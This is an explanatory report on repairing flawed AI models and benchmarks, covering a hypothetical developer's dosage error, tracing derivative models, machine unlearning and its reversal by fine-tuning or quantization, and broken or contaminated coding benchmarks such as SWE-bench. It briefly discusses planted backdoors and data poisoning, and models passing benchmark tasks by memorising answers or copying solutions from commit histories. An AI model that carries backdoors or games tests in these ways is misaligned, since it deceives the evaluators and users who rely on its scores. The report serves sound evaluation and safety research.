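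The two studies looked at different behaviours and used different kinds of further training, so they don't contradict each other. The behaviour that Hu and colleagues studied probably persisted because clean data seldom contains the trigger, so nothing in it discourages the behaviour. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on discharge letters would leave Larch's error unchanged unless the letters included dose conversions. A flaw that shows up in many everyday answers should be easier to train away.

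Further training can also undo a repair. For example, fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a developer had made a model unlearn. If Larch shows that *W*\* is free of the flaw, that evidence applies to *W*\* but not to the fine-tunes that people later make from it.

### Finding the derivatives

Nobody can warn the owners of derivative models without first finding those models. Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face using the parent models that their makers had recorded. Counting only fine-tunes, they found 191,072 parent-child pairs, 40,922 three-generation chains and 10,965 four-generation chains. When they included other kinds of derivative, some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

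A warning passed from parent model to child model would often get lost in such a tree. If nine in ten makers passed it on, it would survive five steps 59% of the time and 40 steps 1.5% of the time.

Warnings about a model usually go on its model card, the page that describes it. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of all models. Nearly every model with a recorded relative had one, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated. A card that a program fills in from a template is unlikely to mention a flaw in the model's grandparent.

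Even compulsory notices get lost, as licences show. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids some uses, such as making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the Gemma terms. Yet Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids those uses. Across all the families, about 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent. A warning about a flaw usually has no legal force, so it would probably get lost more often.

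The map also misses some relationships. It includes only the parent models that makers recorded, and it treats different sizes of the same model, such as two sizes of Qwen1.5, as separate families. If a developer trained both sizes on the same bad batch of data, both could have the flaw, but the map wouldn't link them.

When records are missing, a test may identify a model's parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which the maker adds to a model in advance, from fingerprints, which testers take from the weights or behaviour of an unmodified model. Larch didn't add a watermark, so it would need a fingerprint.

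Nikolić and colleagues' test needs only a model's answers. It measures how often the suspect model and its possible parent choose the same next word, then checks whether they agree significantly more often than the suspect does with each of a set of unrelated control models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships (its recall). In the more varied of the two collections, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models.

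The test's precision depends heavily on the control models. With only four, chosen at random, it fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independently developed medical models may resemble each other just because they share a subject, which is a real danger for Larch. The test may also miss a derivative that has been fine-tuned so heavily that it no longer resembles its parent closely enough.

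Precision would also be lower in a search of all of Hugging Face, where almost every model is unrelated to Larch's. Suppose Larch checks 10,000 models, of which 100 are descended from its own, and the test finds 85% of the descendants but wrongly flags one in 200 of the other models. The test would correctly flag 85 models, wrongly flag about 50 and miss 15 descendants. Precision was close to 100% when Nikolić and colleagues gave the test a single suspected parent, as Larch would, but most of the models in their larger collection really were derivatives.

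Tests that read the weights can use more information, and the one in the first section identified the parent of all 13 models it was tried on. But a test with a true success rate of only 79% would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time, so this result doesn't show that such tests are nearly perfect. They also can't be used on a model that its owner keeps on a server. For such models, *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect's text answers and the source model's probabilities for each next word. Like the test by Nikolić and colleagues, it assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade detection.

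Correctly matching a derivative to its parent doesn't establish whether the derivative has been repaired. The corrected and flawed versions of Larch's model would agree on nearly every random prompt, so a parentage test might not show which of them the derivative came from. For this flaw, Larch would do better to test each suspected derivative on a hundred dose conversions. Parentage matters more for a flaw like the one Hu and colleagues planted, because ordinary tests don't reveal it and a derivative's ancestry may be the only reason to suspect the flaw.

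## What an unlearning claim establishes

Larch can't help the owners of derivatives until it has corrected weights to offer them. Training a new model takes time and money, so it might instead alter the flawed one until the model behaves as if the bad batch had never existed. Researchers call this unlearning, but they use the word for three different results:

- Retraining without the data. Larch trains again without the batch, so nothing in the new weights comes from it.
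- Approximate equivalence. Larch alters the old weights and shows that the result is statistically close to what retraining would have produced.
- Suppression. Larch makes wrong doses rarer in the model's answers, without comparing it with a retrained model.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that suppression should not be called unlearning, because readers can't tell which of the two a paper's method is meant to achieve. For example, a model that refuses every question about doses no longer gives wrong doses, but a model retrained without the faulty data would answer most of those questions.

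How much training the company must repeat depends on when the flaw entered. Larch's batch came in during post-training, so restarting from a checkpoint saved just before that stage would spare the company most of the work. If the flaw came from a bad document in the pre-training data, the company would have to repeat nearly all of the training, which most unlearning research tries to avoid.

### Equivalence to retraining, in numbers

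Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard definition of approximate equivalence. An unlearning procedure qualifies if both of these always hold:

Pr[*A*(*D* − *S*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] + δ

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D* − *S*) ∈ *R*] + δ

- *D* is the training data, *S* is the part to forget (the forget set), and *D* − *S* is the rest.
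- *A* is the training procedure, and *A*(*D*) is the model it produces. Two runs give different models, so the definition is about probabilities.
- *U* is the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model and the data and returns an altered model.
- *R* is any set of possible models, such as all those that get a certain dose wrong.
- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and e is about 2.718.
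- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal.

Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 models retrained without the batch would still get a certain conversion wrong, and let *p* be the share of unlearned models that do. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, e^ε is about 1.105. The first line requires 0.02 ≤ 1.105*p* + 0.001, so *p* must be at least 0.017. The second requires *p* ≤ 1.105 × 0.02 + 0.001, so *p* can be at most 0.023. Between 17 and 23 unlearned models in 1,000 may get the conversion wrong. With ε = 3 and the same δ, the range is about 1 to 400 in 1,000, so a claim that leaves out ε and δ establishes very little.

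The definition requires some wrong answers because the aim is to match a retrained model, not a perfect one. It also covers every possible *R*, including properties that nobody has thought of testing, so it would rule out large changes in the kind of rare omission that worried Redwood Research. But because the definition describes a procedure, confirming that it is met takes a proof or a great many runs, not a test of one finished model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that researchers developed nearly all the methods with such proofs for older systems such as classifiers, and that these methods don't carry over easily to generative AI. Claims about language models usually rest on tests instead.

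A retrained model may also still contain the information that unlearning was supposed to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, which is the chance that a model gives an example's label if it trained on that example, minus the chance if it didn't. Mislabelled examples tend to score high. If models trained on Larch's batch give a certain wrong dose 90% of the time and models trained without it do so 2% of the time, the score is 0.88. A true fact that appears on thousands of web pages scores near zero for any one page, so deleting that page barely changes how often a model gives the fact.

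For this reason, they call removing particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing everything in the data that taught the same behaviour. If careless websites make the same mistake about micrograms, Larch could untrain its batch perfectly and still have a model that sometimes gets doses wrong.

### How the main methods work

Training on separate shards reduces the retraining needed for exact removal. A developer splits the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This avoids 95% of the retraining if all the bad data is in one shard, but ten deletions scattered at random would mean retraining about eight models. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer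 must plan for such methods before training, so nobody can apply them afterwards to a model like Llama 3. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes another form of exact deletion, for language models with billions of weights.

Gradient-based methods start from the finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a common one called gradient difference:

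1. Collect a forget set of unwanted examples and a retain set of examples the model should still handle well.
2. Measure the model's loss on both. Loss is high when the model gives a text low probability.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.
4. Repeat until the model does badly on the forget set.

The loss on a text with probability *p* is −log *p*, which has no upper limit. It is 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, and 13.8 when *p* is one in a million. Training can therefore keep raising the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text, and damage its other abilities. According to Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this by using a bounded objective. But Triantafillou and colleagues describe a finding that both NPO and training that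 raises the loss directly can move probability from the forgotten sentence to paraphrases of it.

Another problem for Larch is that these methods lower the probability of "5 micrograms" without specifically raising that of "5,000 micrograms". Larch would do better to train the model on the right answer. Yoon and colleagues call this knowledge editing, because it overwrites an answer without removing the influence of the old data. Editing may well give Larch a safer model, but it doesn't support a claim of unlearning.

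Other methods change the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model reads a text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains chosen layers so that their activations move in a random direction when the text resembles the forget set and stay as they were for the retain set. The model then handles text on the forgotten subject as if it were scrambled. Circuit breaking does something similar with LoRA adapters.

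| Method | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A whole training run, or every stage after the flaw entered | The deleted data did not shape the weights |
| Separate shards | Planning in advance, weaker component models, and retraining of each affected shard | The same as full retraining |
| Gradient-based methods | A short fine-tuning run, and often some damage to other skills | None |
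| Changing activations | A short fine-tuning run, and often some damage to other skills | None |

### What the early benchmarks measured

The methods without guarantees depend on benchmarks, and two of these, TOFU and WMDP, established the usual approach in 2024. TOFU trains a model on facts about invented authors, then tests whether a method can make it forget some of them. The main test compares the resulting model with a retrained one. It divides the probability of the right answer to each question by that of wrong answers, and checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. This fits the definition well, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers had used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce an answer as success.

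WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that might help someone build a weapon. The questions aren't tied to any particular part of a model's training data, so a low score shows that a subject has been suppressed. They were also too easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

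Later evaluations use several criteria. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods on TOFU and on MUSE, another 2024 benchmark, using four criteria: forgetting, preserving other knowledge, hiding from outsiders what the model had forgotten, and giving the provider evidence of deletion. No method met all four on TOFU. The only one that preserved other knowledge well enough also revealed what the model had forgotten.

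Under a new criterion for evidence, the provider takes the log-probability of each word under the original model, subtracts its log-probability under the new model, and averages the differences over an answer. If the average difference is large for the deleted data and small for everything else, the provider can show that it treated the deleted data differently. Tiwary and colleagues add a training step that pushes the average difference for deleted data up to 6, which makes each word about 400 times less likely on average.

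But a large gap shows only that the provider changed something. A retrained model might show a much smaller gap, especially for text it could predict from other data. To hide the gap from users, the proposed system also has the original model draft its answers, then uses the gap to identify and reject drafts of deleted material. The original weights, with everything they learned, are therefore still in use, so even if the system performs well, it only suppresses the material in a hosted service.

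### Whether the knowledge comes back

Many researchers now judge unlearning by a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model again and see how quickly the forgotten knowledge returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made Yi-6B forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code, using six methods at four training strengths. One gradient-based method reduced the model's accuracy on this forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, accuracy was back to about 77%.

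However, this was the hardest version of the test, because the fine-tuning data contained the material the model was supposed to have forgotten. Even a model that had never seen it would have learned something from the same pass. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other data restored the knowledge more slowly. They also report one case where the forgetting seemed permanent and did little other damage, but describe this combination as exceptionally hard to achieve.

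Lee and colleagues included the missing comparison, with a model that had never learned the skill. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second, clean model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the clean one, on Korean text as well as English, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the clean model learned it. The same happened when they trained a model to forget multiplication and division.

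Yoon and colleagues allow developers to judge whether two models are "approximately equivalent" by comparing either their weights or their behaviour, and this result shows that the choice matters. The imitating model behaved very much like the clean one, but something left in its weights made Korean easy to recover. A claim based on behaviour may be enough for people who only send prompts to a hosted model, but not for those who will fine-tune the weights.

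Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can restore forgotten knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the suppression quickly wore off. A hospital firm that fine-tunes an unlearned model on discharge letters could undo the repair without knowing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures to syntax. If so, checking that the new data avoids the forgotten subject may not be enough.

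Newer unlearning methods are harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that most methods mainly change the dominant components of a model's activations, which fine-tuning easily restores, and that changes to minor components are harder to undo. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than common methods, but not as well as retraining did.

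### Rounding away the repair

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that compressing a model can restore unlearned knowledge without any training. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if unlearning changed a weight only slightly, compression may round the old and new values to the same number.

If a model's weights lie between −1 and 1, a four-bit format divides this range into 16 steps of 0.125. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.41, both values round to 0.375, which erases the repair to that weight. For weights spread evenly across the range, rounding would erase 92% of changes this size. An eight-bit format has 256 steps of about 0.008, so a change of 0.01 always alters the rounded value.

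A hobbyist who quantized Larch's unlearned model to four bits could therefore get nearly the same model as one who quantized the flawed original. Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better but are more likely to damage other skills. However, Xu, Yue and colleagues found that when unlearning had also made a model collapse on the material it was meant to retain, quantization did not bring the unlearned knowledge back, although fine-tuning sometimes did.

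### Distilling into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first suppressed the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new model with random starting weights to imitate the altered model. The new model picked up the altered model's remaining behavior without the suppressed skill. In some cases it relearned that skill almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

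This fits the subliminal learning experiments, in which traits passed most strongly between models that started from the same weights. A student with random weights does not share its teacher's starting weights. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also found that students memorised less of their training data than models trained in the usual way.

The process takes about as much computation as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues tried starting the student partway between the old weights and random ones. They multiplied each old weight by 1 − α, with α between 0 and 1, and added a little noise. A higher α made the forgetting more durable but required more training to recover the other skills. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.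 It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which helps a developer who can't find every bad document.

The method worked less well on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. Forgetting lasted longer, but the average score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to retraining with only 0.015% as much data as the original developers used. Results also depend on the condition of the teacher model. *DUET* (2026) reports that student models trained from a teacher damaged by gradient ascent forgot poorly and also lost general knowledge.

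### Filtering before training

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strict version of their filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list on dangerous biology, about 8% of the pre-training data. A milder version ran some of these documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

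O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The models resisted far better than unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on them. Earlier research had undone other safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers think collecting good data would be harder for an attacker, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

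Filtering training data only keeps knowledge out of a model's weights. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage.

Filtering has also worked poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, it should work better on Larch's dosage error than on OpenAI's goblins. But Larch didn't know about the error when it trained the model, so it would have to retrain the model to use filtering now.

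### When suppression is enough

Bogen and colleagues argue that no form of unlearning can do everything that lawmakers and companies hope for, because controlling a model's data, its outputs and their uses are separate problems. Deleting data doesn't prevent an output, since a model can combine what remains. The image generator CommonCanvas, for example, trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs of him. Blocking an output leaves the data's influence in the weights, and a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Controlling outputs also doesn't control their uses, since even a harmless answer can help someone do harm.

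They also doubt that anyone can decide exactly what to delete. A student could work out the formula of a toxic molecule from ordinary school chemistry, but a model without school chemistry would be much less useful.

One reply is that if the harm comes from what users see, it is enough for the model not to show them the harmful material. This argument is strong for a hosted model, because outsiders can't compress its weights, they can fine-tune them only if the provider offers that service, and the provider can improve a filter whenever somebody gets past it. Bogen and colleagues accept much of this. They mention a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court that required Google to hide certain search results in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. They say suppression seems to be what people really want in many cases.

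For Larch's hosted chat model, the dose filter could protect patients better than retraining, because a retrained model may still make mistakes. With the filter, the model would still count only as mitigated. This argument doesn't work for the reasoning model, because users can run it without the filter.

Suppression also fails when people object to the use of the data itself. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the model later refuses to repeat that reasoning but is still better at mathematics because of it, the developer has kept the benefit. To check for this, testers need new mathematics problems and a comparison model that was not trained on the data.

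### When Larch finds only part of the bad data

Everything so far assumes that Larch knows which examples to remove. Suppose it finds only 1,600 of the 2,000 swapped pairs. Retraining without those 1,600 would still include the other 400, so retraining is no longer the ideal result. Researchers call this problem corrective unlearning. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) calls the share of bad data found γ (gamma), which is 0.8 in this example, and reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when γ is below 0.8.

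Even finding 80% of the pairs may not be enough. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tampered with 1% of a training set, treated 80% of the tampered examples as found, and retrained without them. The harmful effects remained. The backdoor experiments in the previous section suggest why, since about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. If Larch's error were equally easy to learn, the company would have to find more than 1,750 of the 2,000 pairs.

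One method did much better in one case, removing a backdoor with only 10% of the tampered examples identified, although the model's general accuracy fell. The tampered examples had taught an image classifier to respond to a small added pattern, so the known examples all shared that pattern. The method failed completely when the researchers had mixed up the labels of two classes. Larch's swapped columns look more like the mixed-up labels, so it shouldn't count on a method that generalises from a few examples. It would do better to search its records for every file that went through the same faulty step.

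### What the claim has to state

A developer who can afford to retrain the full model should release the retrained version, and then doesn't need to claim that an unlearned model is equivalent to it. Unlearning claims therefore usually depend on a substitute for the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues suggest repeating only the affected training stage, retraining at a smaller scale, or using the best checkpoint from before the bad data arrived. The developer should say which substitute it used and how it might differ from a fully retrained model.

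If Larch unlearned the batch from its reasoning model, a sound claim might look like this:

| The claim states | Larch's version |
|---|---|
| The exact weights | Reasoning model 1.1, identified by the hash of its full-precision file |
| The data targeted | All 2,000 pairs in the batch, after a search for other files with swapped columns |
| The comparison model | A smaller model trained without the batch, set against a twin that trained on it and then went through the same unlearning |
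| The tests | 1,000 dose conversions in varied wording, with error rates for version 1.1 and both smaller models |
| Further training and compression | Error rates after 500 steps on discharge letters, after 500 steps on the bad pairs, and after rounding to four bits |
| The copies replaced | The file on Hugging Face, but not earlier downloads, the hospital firm's fine-tune or the hobbyist's copy |

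Larch should publish the number of questions along with the error rates, because a model that makes no mistakes in 300 conversions could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%. If version 1.1 passes every test but relearns the wrong doses from the bad pairs much faster than a clean model learns them, Larch has evidence that unlearning suppressed the wrong doses rather than removing them.

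The last row tells the hospital firm that none of this evidence covers its own fine-tune, which it still has to rebuild and test.

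## Flawed benchmarks, reported scores and papers

Unlearning doesn't help the university group, whose benchmark, scores and paper came directly from Larch's faulty batch. Suppose each of the benchmark's 300 questions asks which of two answers is better. With every key swapped, a model that officially scored 20% picked the better answer 80% of the time. If the group kept the models' choices, it can re-mark all dozen models in minutes, and the ranking reverses. The paper is harder to fix because people have already read it, cited it and saved copies.

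### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that the project's developers made in response. The model sees the issue and the code as it was before that change, and writes its own solution. The model gets credit only if its solution passes every hidden test, both those that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

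The developers wrote these tests to check their own change, so the tests can reject other good solutions. In 2024, OpenAI tried to repair the benchmark by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

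- 35.5% had tests that were too strict, because they demanded details of one particular solution.
- 18.8% had tests for things that the task description did not mention.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too strict. In the issue, a user asked for Pylint's code diagrams to include variables' declared types. The developers added a function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A model can write a working solution with a different function name and fail with an import error before any test of the diagrams runs.

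Tests can also check too little. If the Pylint tests had covered only text variables, a model could have passed with code that ignored every other type. OpenAI's February audit was unlikely to find tasks with such weak tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and weak tests let faulty code pass.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%), which is 16.4% of all 500 tasks in Verified. The 16.4% is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all of Verified, because models are likely to fail tasks with unreasonable tests, and the choice of tasks to audit therefore probably overrepresents them.

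If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, averaged over five runs. Even if the model passed all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the flawed ones in an average run. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or learned them in training.

OpenAI had evidence of such learning, called contamination, in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that its description did not explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

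OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had access to the official solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one Django task when given only the task's identification number.

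OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation after four and a half months, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date as 8 July 2026.

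Others had independently found problems with Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. In the discussion, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had reported this to the maintainers but received no reply.

### How much of a score comes from broken tasks

OpenAI counted Pro's broken tasks in two ways, both starting from the 286 of 731 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

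The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least 10.3 points of the best score must have come from broken tasks.

| Share of tasks broken | Share of sound tasks | Minimum contribution of broken tasks to a score of 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and researcher) | 72.6% | 7.7 points |
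| 30% (OpenAI's overall estimate) | 70% | 10.3 points |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 65.9% | 14.4 points |

Weak tests explain some of this, because incomplete solutions can pass them. But the engineers considered weak tests the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. By their count, then, tasks with a different main problem, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description, account for at least 5 points (about 37 tasks).

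A model might pass such a task by working out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, or by remembering the solution. OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model recited a complete official solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes to the code), which is why the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro.

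Scores have risen by more than the broken tasks could account for. With 30% of tasks broken, a model that scores 80.3% passed between 72% and 100% of the sound tasks, while one that scores 23.3% passed at most 33% of them. But the broken tasks could account for a small difference between models. In Anthropic's table, GPT-5.4 scores 57.7% on Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 53.4%, a gap of about 31 tasks, and about 219 tasks are broken.

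### Which repairs need a new run

How much work a correction takes depends on the flaw and on what the testers saved.

| Flaw | Repair to the benchmark | What to do about old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict or too weak | Rewrite the tests | Run the new tests on the saved solutions |
| Task not worth repairing | Drop it | Average the remaining results again |
| Description vague or misleading | Rewrite it | Have the models attempt the task again |
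| Solution visible during the test | Hide it | Have the models attempt the task again |
| Solution in a model's training data | Write new tasks | Treat that model's old score as doubtful |

Rescoring takes little compute because the models don't have to run again. It is also fair, since the hidden tests are never shown to the model and different tests would not have changed the code it wrote. But testers need that code to apply a new test. A record of passes and failures for each task, of the kind *Every Eval Ever* collects, only lets them drop a task.

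Contamination is different because part of the flaw is in the model. Even if OpenAI deleted every public copy of Verified, the models that learned the answers would still retain them. Unlearning might make those answers harder to recall, though such claims are open to doubt. Writing new tasks is usually easier, but these can also end up in training data once published.

Testers can estimate how much contamination has raised a score. Anthropic did this for SWE-bench by having a Claude model compare each solution with the official one and estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that the solution came from memory. The company then recalculated the scores without the tasks on which any of the compared models passed a set threshold. A threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each version of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified,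 the lead before the removal was 13.1 points.

Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement. That seems right for most of the lead, but the 93.9% score is less certain. Anthropic's own results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. A check for copied code might also miss a model that remembers only the name of a required function and writes the rest itself.

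Another method is to change the questions. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts. It altered 100 items so that each had a different answer but about the same difficulty, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so they were probably not relying on memorised answers. For a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic could not readily write equivalent questions and left the score out.

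### New scores for old models

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also has new scores for earlier models. While testing the new model on AI research tasks, the company found a bug that had limited every model to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even those that could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6 and put the updated scores in the new card, adding that they did not affect its earlier safety decisions. The old scores do not appear beside them, so readers have to compare two documents to see what changed.

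In the second correction, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader for CharXiv and for FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes failed to give its marks in the right format, which lowered the scores. Re-marking saved answers would have been enough if only the grader had changed, but Anthropic had also given the models new tools, so it reran all the earlier models.

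With tools, Opus 4.6 now scores 75.1% on FigQA and Mythos Preview scores 89.0%. These scores can be compared with each other but not with those in older system cards, because the difference would also reflect changes to the grader and the tools.

A tester can report scores on both the old and repaired versions of a benchmark, as Anthropic did with Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Mythos Preview scored 82% on version 2.0. Anthropic then tested it with the maintainers' latest fixes for version 2.1 and with time limits of four hours, roughly four times as long as before, and the score rose to 92.1%. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic kept the 82% in its summary table and reported the higher score separately. Because it changed the tasks and the time limits together, readers can't tell how much of Mythos Preview's ten-point gain came from the repairs.

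The card also has a dated changelog, which lists corrections made the day after publication. One of them removed a quotation that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. The changelog works well for readers of the Mythos card, but the new scores for Opus 4.6 are also in that card. Unless Anthropic also amended the February card for Opus 4.6, its readers will find the old scores and no warning.

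### Research that relied on Qwen2.5

A contaminated benchmark can also mislead researchers who are testing a training method. In 2025 several papers reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model's mathematics with very little information about the right answers. Some researchers used only a few labelled problems, while others rewarded the model for being confident or for agreeing with itself. Shao and colleagues even found improvements when they gave rewards at random. Most of these results came from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, and the methods did little for Meta's Llama.

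Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen2.5 had already seen the questions by giving it the first part of a problem and letting it continue. For example, after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then the correct answer, 7. Given the same opening, Llama made up a different question.

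The table shows how often each model reproduced the last 40% of a problem exactly after reading the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The tests in the last two rows are newer. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it should have completed some of those problems too.

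A low score on this test doesn't prove a benchmark is clean, since a model may have learned a problem in different words. Qwen completed only 0.4% of the problems in another set, Minerva Math, but *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists it as contaminated for the same model. The paper also reports signs of memorised answers in Qwen3-8B, although random rewards brought them out less strongly. It reports no such effect in Llama or OLMo.

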